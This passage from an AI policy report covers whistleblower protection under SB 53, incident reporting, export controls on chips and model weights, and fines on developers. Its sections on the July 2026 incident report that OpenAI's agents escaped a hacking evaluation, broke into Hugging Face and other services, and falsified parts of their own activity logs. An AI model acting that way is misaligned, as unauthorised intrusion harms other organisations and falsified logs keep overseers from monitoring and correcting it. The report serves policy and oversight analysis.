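Employees can report what their managers missed or chose to leave out, and no deadline applies to them. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain staff who report dangers to the authorities or within the company. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that employers must tell staff about their rights and maintain an anonymous reporting channel.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. The final text protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If an engineer on a product team sees an AI agent enter another company's systems, and her managers decide to tell nobody, she may not qualify because safety isn't her job. Even a colleague on the safety team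 would need reasonable cause to believe either that the company had broken SB 53 or that its conduct posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Hiding the incident may not break the law if it falls outside the reporting duty.

Europe's protection for whistleblowers is wider. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. A worker may go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger. However, most frontier developers employ their researchers in the United States, where a dismissed worker would struggle to use the directive in court.

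ARI would let a whistleblower's disclosure start a government examination of the developer. This would make such reports more useful, because one employee rarely has all the evidence, and examiners could collect the rest.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of these duties came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nearly everything the public learned about the break-in came from voluntary disclosure.

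| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call let the test continue |
| July | The agents break into Hugging Face over a weekend |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the agents also used accounts on four other services |
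| 10 August | A California official tells legislators that the incident fell below the reporting threshold |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

The June alert became public only through the August report, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By then, Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release.

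The definition in SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore describes the exclusion too broadly when it explains the gap by saying that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside this exclusion. They found it harder to say whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and harder still to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

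In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited to study the agents' behaviour, reported that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This evidence of deception strengthens the case that the incident was reportable, though the question of catastrophic risk remains open. The state's official had given his view more than two weeks before the groups reported. An official who must decide from a company's first announcement will often lack the facts needed to apply the definition.

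| Rule | Would it have required a report? |
|---|---|
| SB 53, incident report | No, according to the state; arguable on the text |
| SB 53, summary of internal-use risks | Only if OpenAI had assessed such a risk, and then in confidence |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force, and the definition is the same |
| EU code of practice | Probably, within five days, if the breach counted as serious |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress | Probably not, because it leaves out structured testing |

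The European code fits this case best because it names cyberattacks and doesn't require injury. OpenAI has signed it, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. The prototype was not, so a company could dispute whether it had to report the prototype's part in the attack. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after the breach. OpenAI told reporters that it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities, but did not say which.

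The AI Kill Switch Act shows how easily a drafter can miss this kind of event. Its sponsors cited the breach when they introduced the bill on 23 July, but their draft dated from 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything. As *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, the draft required reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring companies to disclose such hacks. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require monitoring for conduct that could break another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI backed SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

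The legislature's session ended on 31 August. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety plans and signed two laws creating a framework for independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Getting the government enough information about serious incidents was still one of California's unfinished tasks in November, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53.

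### The American and Chinese incident channel

An agent that leaves a laboratory in California could just as easily attack a bank in Shanghai. If Chinese investigators traced the attack to the United States but couldn't tell who had ordered it, they might take it for an act of the American government. Hugging Face spent at least five days similarly unsure who was behind an attack.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese government's version says "AI incidents" instead. The two governments also set up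 a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and planned its next round for November, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports.

In the announcement, the two sides promise to create a channel for reporting incidents, but they do not commit to reporting anything. The announcement does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. A government that knew of a runaway agent and kept quiet would not break any commitment in it.

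In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, but the agreement covered only the link. In 1971 they added a duty to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. An AI agreement could add a similar duty, for instance by requiring notice within 24 hours when one country's AI agents enter critical infrastructure in the other.

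Even then, the US government could pass on only what it knew, and no American law clearly required OpenAI to tell it about the July breach. The channel's usefulness therefore depends on domestic reporting in both the United States and China.

### Why reports go missing

A report reaches a regulator only if the developer notices the incident, decides that it falls under the rule, and then files. As a rough model,

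reports = incidents × share noticed × share judged reportable × share filed

If 100 incidents happen in a year and the three shares are 50%, 40% and 50%, the regulator receives ten reports.

The July breach illustrates how hard it can be to recognize an incident. OpenAI's tools picked up warning signs, but staff judged that the test could continue. According to Mission Local, Reuters connected OpenAI's agents in early September to the undisclosed hijacking of a German website in May. Better monitoring would help, although an agent that falsifies its logs makes monitoring less reliable.

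Narrow definitions exclude more incidents from reporting. A company that wants to avoid a report can, without lying, call an escape a test artefact or treat ten related intrusions as a single event. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident depends on words such as "deceptive" and "materially", and a company's lawyers will usually favour the reading that requires no filing.

Reporting an incident also carries risks for a company, since the report can become evidence in a lawsuit and frighten customers. After OpenAI's disclosure, California's attorney general opened an investigation and members of Congress demanded records, while companies that had said nothing attracted no comparable attention. KQED noted at the time that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned against taking the other companies' silence as proof that they had none. Meta disclosed an incident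 of its own within days.

A regulator can estimate how many incidents it is missing if outsiders also look for them. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, while victims and researchers independently find 15, six of which developers also reported. This suggests that developers report 40% of incidents (six out of 15). The true total would then be about 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50, including 21 incidents that appear on neither list. Ecologists use this method to count fish. It assumes that the two lists are independent, but a spectacular breach is likely to appear on both, so the real total would probably be higher than 50.

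### What aviation found

Air traffic controllers in Denmark used to risk punishment and bad publicity if they reported their own mistakes. In 2001 the Danish parliament made reporting compulsory but confidential and largely free of penalties. The country's air traffic control service received about 980 reports in the first year of the new system, up from about 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft passing too close to each other rose from roughly 15 to between 40 and 50.

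Danish controllers filed 65 times as many reports within a year because they had begun to report events that they previously kept to themselves, including many small ones, not because the skies had become that much more dangerous.

The United States has run a voluntary aviation reporting system since 1976 and has collected more than two million reports. Pilots and controllers send them to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone and removes names before it publishes. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime. Airline travel became much safer over those decades. Reporting doesn't explain all of that improvement, since aircraft and training also got better, but the long rise in the number of reports clearly did not reflect a rise in deaths.

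The same could happen with AI. Suppose that, in the model above, better monitoring and a clearer rule raise the three shares to 70%, 70% and 80%, while incidents fall from 100 to 80. The regulator would then receive 31 reports instead of ten. A headline saying that reports had tripled would be accurate but would wrongly suggest that incidents had risen.

A rise in reported incidents can also mean that more incidents are happening, so a regulator needs other figures to interpret it. If victims discover a shrinking share of incidents before developers do, reporting is probably improving. Companies can hardly hide deaths or intrusions into hospitals, so if those increase, the danger is probably increasing too. The regulator also needs to know how much the systems are used, because 20 incidents in five million hours of agent work is a lower rate than ten in one million.

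Aviation's methods would need some changes. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides who the pilot is because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a reader could often guess which company an anonymous report described. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine several incidents into one anonymised report. Immunity is also harder to justify for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars than for an air traffic controller who made an honest mistake. A law could bar the report from being used as evidence but leave the company liable for the underlying harm.

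### What companies have filed so far

The public has almost no evidence about the quality of confidential filings. At the hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this difficulty. The law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

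The published safety frameworks are easier to judge, but their wording can leave compliance in dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". SB 53 holds a company to its own framework, so vague wording makes a breach harder to prove.

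OpenAI's voluntary account of the July breach was far more detailed than SB 53 would have required, but a regulator might not have accepted its limits. The outside researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the irregular activity had begun by May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and responded.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of incident reports. The first summary could show no incidents, even though it will cover a year in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their systems had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

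## Control of transfers across borders

Limits on training and duties to report apply only where the government that imposed them has authority. If chips or a finished model reach a country without such rules, people there can do what the rules forbid elsewhere. Governments therefore also restrict exports. Their restrictions on AI exports have focused on chips, but the technology crosses borders in at least five forms.

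| What crosses the border | What a licence or ban would cover | Where someone could check | How easily a copy escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sale, shipment and resale | Factories, ports, data centres | Nobody can copy a chip, so smugglers have to move each one |
| Model weights | Sending the file abroad or publishing it | The developer's own network, before the file leaves | One leaked copy is enough |
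| Remote use of a computing centre | Renting chips to customers from certain countries | The centre's customer records | The chips stay put, but the customer can download a model trained on them |
| Access to a running model | Accounts for certain users | The developer's account checks and usage records | The weights stay with the developer, but the user keeps the answers |
| Knowledge | Teaching, hiring and publication | Visa and employment records, reviews before publication | Nobody can withdraw a paper that others have read |

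American law already treats some conversations as exports. If an engineer in Texas explains controlled chip technology to a Chinese citizen in the same office, the engineer's employer may need a licence. Since October 2022, Americans have also needed a licence to help factories in China make advanced chips. Published research is exempt, so export controls stop covering a new training method as soon as its inventors post a paper about it.

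### From the factory to the data centre

Chips are easiest to control when they are made. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. A government with TSMC's cooperation could count every chip the company makes. After that, the chips pass to server makers, exporters, resellers and data centres in dozens of countries, and each of them knows less about where a chip is going.

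The exporter decides whether a shipment needs a licence, and relies on the buyer to say who will use it. Customs officers can compare the papers with the crate, but false papers may look genuine. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which the labels gave Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time, so nothing seemed wrong when the goods left. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN.

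The largest case passed through every one of these points. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and signed papers naming itself as the final user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025.

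Inspectors have their last chance to check for the chips at the data centre or warehouse. Super Micro's compliance team visited in August 2025 and counted 2,107 servers, which prosecutors say were non-working replicas. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a camera recorded men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Of the three defendants, the broker Willy Sun pleaded guilty in November, Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

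Both inspections relied on features that a smuggler could fake with a printer or glue. An inspector who switched on a random sample of the servers and ran a short program on them would have found the replicas within minutes.

### The American rules in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. It rates chips by total processing performance:

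TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number processed

For an Nvidia H100, that is 990 × 16, or about 15,800.

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licences to sell advanced computing chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now reviews applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a set limit. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. The exporter must certify that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

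The laboratory can confirm what leaves the United States but not what happens to it afterwards. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* doubts that BIS can enforce the conditions, because the agency has few resources and no jurisdiction in China.

BIS licensed sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (2026). That is close to the maximum of one million that IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) had estimated the rule could permit. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four Chinese companies the committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms.

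Few of the chips seem to have arrived. The records mark them "Approved, not shipped", and in July a senior commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China's own import licensing was part of the reason. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China altogether (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*).

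For years, American rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips in places like Malaysia instead of owning them. BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s.

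A data centre could therefore rent 700 H100s to Chinese customers without triggering the rule. At the speeds assumed earlier, 700 chips would need more than 11 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations and about 41 days to complete one of 10²⁴, which is MIRI's limit. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, but a customer that rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators might stay below the threshold at every site and still have 7,000 chips for experiments.

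The rule also depends on what the seller knows. A shell company in Singapore can hide its Chinese parent, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the existing controls can't work unless providers have to identify their customers. Data centres that already served Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Location checks are not yet compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was negotiating in November as part of the annual defence bill, would require a way to tell whether exported chips had been diverted. The Commerce Department could choose inspections, statements from the company or signals from the chip. Nvidia's trade association has called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom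 America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections, which operators could prepare for, and gives the department up to a year to impose the first requirements. The Super Micro case supports the first objection, since the stickers were allegedly applied just before an inspection that the buyer knew about.

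### How many chips smugglers have moved

Prosecutors and investigators have reported schemes of very different sizes. In October 2026, a California businessman, Greg Lui, was arrested on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China by falsifying paperwork and shipping them through third countries (US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026)). A Taiwanese indictment alleges that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, bundled into larger contracts. It also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

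Nobody knows how much smuggling these cases represent. Three groups have tried to estimate the total.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. It inferred from sellers' claimed stock that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, but called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS figures to 2025.

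Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate chip smuggling into China. The first starts from alleged diversions totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces that figure for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increases it for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers.

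| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first method's estimate depends mostly on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Suppose that half of the 282,000 alleged chips reached China. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 564,000. If they detect 10%, it is about 1.4 million, and if they detect 80%, it is about 176,000. Epoch AI's central guess is roughly a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, though chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

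The agreement among the three estimates is also less impressive than it seems, because ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's calculation of the resale market both relied on CNAS's work.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price per unit of computing power in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. A gap this large on one route makes the lowest estimates hard to believe, although two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons.

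Epoch AI's tally of missing chips could also be too high, because it may count some chips twice. It treats the Super Micro case and Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, as separate sources. On 8 December, however, prosecutors added a defendant to the Super Micro case and alleged that the conspirators had also diverted technology on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026)).

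Even the central estimate is large enough to matter for a treaty, because a company that gathered a tenth of the 660,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 44 days. Smugglers have also probably delivered far more restricted chips to China than licensed exporters have.

BIS has a small budget for this job. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2024 to police exports of every kind, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, also notes the mismatch between the agency's budget and the trade it polices.

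More money would pay for more inspectors, but BIS also has conflicting duties because it approves sales as well as policing them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

### Why weights are harder to control

Smuggling 10,000 H100s means moving about 1,250 servers, which weigh roughly 160 tonnes, and finding a building with enough power to run them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up only one terabyte. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of ten gigabits per second can send it abroad in about 13 minutes. Customs officers can't recognise it in encrypted traffic, and nothing appears to be missing because the developer still has the original.

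The best place to stop a transfer is therefore inside the developer's network. If the servers that held the trillion-parameter model could send out only ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to extract a full copy. The servers could still send about 2.5 billion tokens of ordinary answers a day. But the limit would not stop an employee with physical access from copying the weights onto a drive, or a company from choosing to send the weights to its own office abroad.

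Chip controls limit what a thief can do with stolen model weights. Someone with a few servers can run a few copies of a large model but cannot serve millions of customers or use thousands of copies for research.

The United States has tried once to license model weights, through the *AI Diffusion Rule* that the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the date by which companies generally had to comply. The Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody learned whether it would have worked. BIS formally removed the control on weights in November 2026.

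The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one. This was sensible, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. But it meant that any developer, in any country, could reduce the number of models the rule covered by publishing the weights of a stronger one.

By the end of 2025, anyone could download DeepSeek-V3 from China, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from the United States and Mistral Large 3 from France. A government that began requiring a licence to publish models today could stop its own developers from publishing their next ones, but it could not control the existing copies of these three or the versions that other people have since trained from them. If only one country required a licence, developers elsewhere could also still publish new models.

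### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation lets a company obtain part of a foreign model's ability without the weights. The company needs only the model's answers, which cross the border as ordinary customer traffic.

At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 500 billion tokens of answers would cost a modest $5 million. A buyer could spread the work over thousands of accounts to avoid attention. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which an enthusiastic ordinary user could easily reach.

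A licence for access to a running model would make developers verify their customers' identities, as banks do. They could then look for groups of accounts that shared payment details or sent systematically varied questions. Intermediaries would be a weak point, because a legitimate business in a permitted country could collect answers and resell them. Strict checks would also shut out students and small firms that have no company papers.

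Distillation works best for skills that the questions covered, and the new model's developer still needs chips to train and run it. The original model's developer can also withhold its step-by-step reasoning, which is often more useful for training than the final answer. Such measures make copying harder but can't prevent it while the model remains useful to the public, and anyone running an open-weight model can generate unlimited answers without an account.

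### Whether chip controls reduce the danger

The best argument for chip controls is that they partly work. On Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and about a third of China's. China therefore had roughly 9% of the total, even with the smuggled chips. That figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, so the share available to China was somewhat larger. Smuggled servers could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would hardly pay if they had good alternatives.

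A chip shortage slows a country's AI development, but whether this makes the world safer depends on how the leading country uses the extra time. Amodei's plan for a slower pace relies on an American lead long enough to allow time for precautions, and chip controls help preserve that lead. If American companies instead use it to build more capable systems sooner, the controls change who reaches a dangerous capability first and may not delay it.

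Critics reply that controls push the target country to make its own chips. James reports that Chinese chips were already taking over the domestic market when the first H200s arrived in August. This is a real drawback, because monitoring under a treaty would then have to cover factories that don't depend on foreign suppliers. But China was pursuing self-sufficiency well before 2022, and when the United States relaxed its rules in January 2026, China restricted imports anyway. Controls probably hastened the substitution, and relaxing them has not reversed it. China's factories also still lack the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines because of export controls.

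The controls also burden countries outside the rivalry. The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted buyers headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Jakarta without a licence, as long as the exporter reports the sale, while an Indonesian university's supplier has to apply for one. BIS had reason to add the requirements, since several smuggling routes ran through Southeast Asia. But a government has less reason to help enforce the rules when foreign firms can get chips more easily than its own firms can, and BIS needs that help to inspect warehouses.

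Export controls may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. American officials seldom present them as a safety measure. After the arrest in October, John Eisenberg, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, promised to protect "the American advantage" in chips. Chinese officials then have good grounds to suspect that an American proposal for monitoring chips has the same aim. But the controls also give Washington something to trade, because a country with all the chips it wants has little reason to negotiate over them.

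### Denial or equal access

Under the present system, one group of countries denies its rivals the best chips. The great practical advantage of this is that the rivals don't have to agree. A respondent in The Millennium Project's survey thought trade blocs and military alliances were by far the most effective level for gaining leverage over commercial and military research.

Some proposals add a reward for joining. In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed *Chips for Peace*, named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply to stop non-members from undercutting them. TIME's *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024) draws a similar argument from nuclear history. Institutions that controlled access to uranium and plutonium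 helped 32 countries operate nuclear power plants, while only nine have nuclear weapons.

Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Chips are even easier to misuse, because a civilian training run can serve military purposes without any conversion. Members of a chip-sharing group would therefore need to inspect how recipients used the hardware, or keep it in their own countries and share only access to approved models.

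The supervised computing centres in the survey are a more ambitious design, and 42% of those who rated them expected them to be effective. A treaty would give every member the same rights to use the chips in these centres.

This design would simplify enforcement, because any powerful chip found outside the centres would be evidence of a violation. Under a system of denial, an inspector who finds a thousand chips in Malaysia still has to establish who owns them, who rents them and whether anyone had a licence. Most draft agreements fall between the two. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of where chips are, three include export controls on AI chips, and only one restricts non-members' access to cloud computing.

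"Symmetric" is hard to define. If 100 members divided the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips equally, each would get about 200,000. Iceland could not use its share, and the United States would lose most of the chips its companies now own. If members could rent out shares they didn't need, poorer countries would earn income, but the richest companies might soon control most of the computing time again. Giving every member the right to buy computing time at the same price would be much easier for the United States to accept, but would do less for countries that couldn't afford it.

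The two designs could also be used in sequence. The countries that control the chip supply could offer to lift their restrictions on any state that moved its own chips into supervised centres. This would give China a reason to join, but only if it believed that access would last. The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, lifted the restriction in July and allowed sales of the better H200 the following January. After these changes, a Chinese negotiator would probably want some of the centres on Chinese soil, where Washington could not switch them off.

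## Penalties for companies

AI safety laws carry milder penalties than American export law, under which a smuggler can go to prison for up to 20 years. Under the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a developer that ignores its duties mainly risks a fine, which in California cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

Legislators could give regulators stronger tools. A regulator might order a company to change a model or take it off the market, revoke the company's licence, or bar the company from the country. Victims can sue for damages, and a law can hold managers personally liable. Few of these tools exist yet for frontier AI.

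| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who acts | European Commission | State attorney general, in court | State attorney general, in court |
| Penalties available from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
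| Orders about a model | Reduce its risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall it | No power to recall a model | No power to recall a model |
| Loss of a licence | No licence to lose | No licence to lose | No licence to lose |
| Fines on managers | None | None | None |

The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of a larger turnover exceeds €15 million. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties intentionally or negligently, withholds documents, supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. For practices that the Act bans, such as harmful manipulation, the maximum rises to 7% of turnover or €35 million.

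California's maximum penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false statement about its risks, or breaks its own safety framework. New York's legislature passed a bill with maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to cut the maximums to roughly California's level.

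### Europe's new powers

The Commission cannot use its new powers quickly. Before it orders a company to do anything, it may open a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer binding commitments. Before fining a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The company can appeal the fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

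A fine within the first four months of the Commission's new powers would have been unusually fast. The Commission opened cases against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024 and fined them 13 months later. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, took about two years. At that pace, a case opened on the first day of the new powers would end between September 2027 and August 2028. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

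A frontier model may be obsolete within two years, so an order to withdraw it could come after most customers have moved to its successor. The Commission would need to act during the investigation or apply its order to later models with the same fault.

Fining American companies can also strain relations with the United States. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in an advertising case in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation.

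### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in his 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator detects and penalises the violation, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains from the violation.

Suppose a company skips a required safety test to release a model early, and the chance of detection is 20%. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the expected fine is at most $200,000. If the maximum is 3% of turnover, a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, and the expected fine is at most €300 million.

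To compare these figures with the gain from earlier release, suppose each day is worth 20 million dollars or euros to the company.

| | $1 million maximum | 3% of a €50 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fine at 20% detection | $200,000 | €300 million |
| Early release worth the same amount | About 14 minutes | 15 days |
| Gain from releasing 30 days early | $600 million | €600 million |
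| Chance of detection needed to deter that | Impossible, even at 100% | More than 40% |

On these assumptions, and ignoring the exchange rate, Europe's maximum fine is 1,500 times larger but would still not deter a company from releasing a month early. The Commission also rarely imposes the maximum. If the company expected a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would equal its gain from releasing a day and a half early.

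An order to withdraw the model could cost the company more than the fine. Suppose Europe accounts for a quarter of the model's value, or €5 million a day, and the Commission keeps the model off the European market for a year. The company would lose about €1.8 billion. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is €365 million. Adding the expected fine brings the total to €665 million, enough to make the early release unprofitable.

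A small fine can still enforce a duty that costs little to perform. Writing and publishing a safety framework may take a few employees several weeks, so a company saves much less than $1 million by refusing. Refusal is also almost certain to be detected, because anyone can see whether the company has published a framework. SB 53's fines are therefore probably adequate for its publication duties. They are much too small for a rule that would make a company postpone a release, or for a duty that applies to internal use, which outsiders can't see.

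### What the formula leaves out

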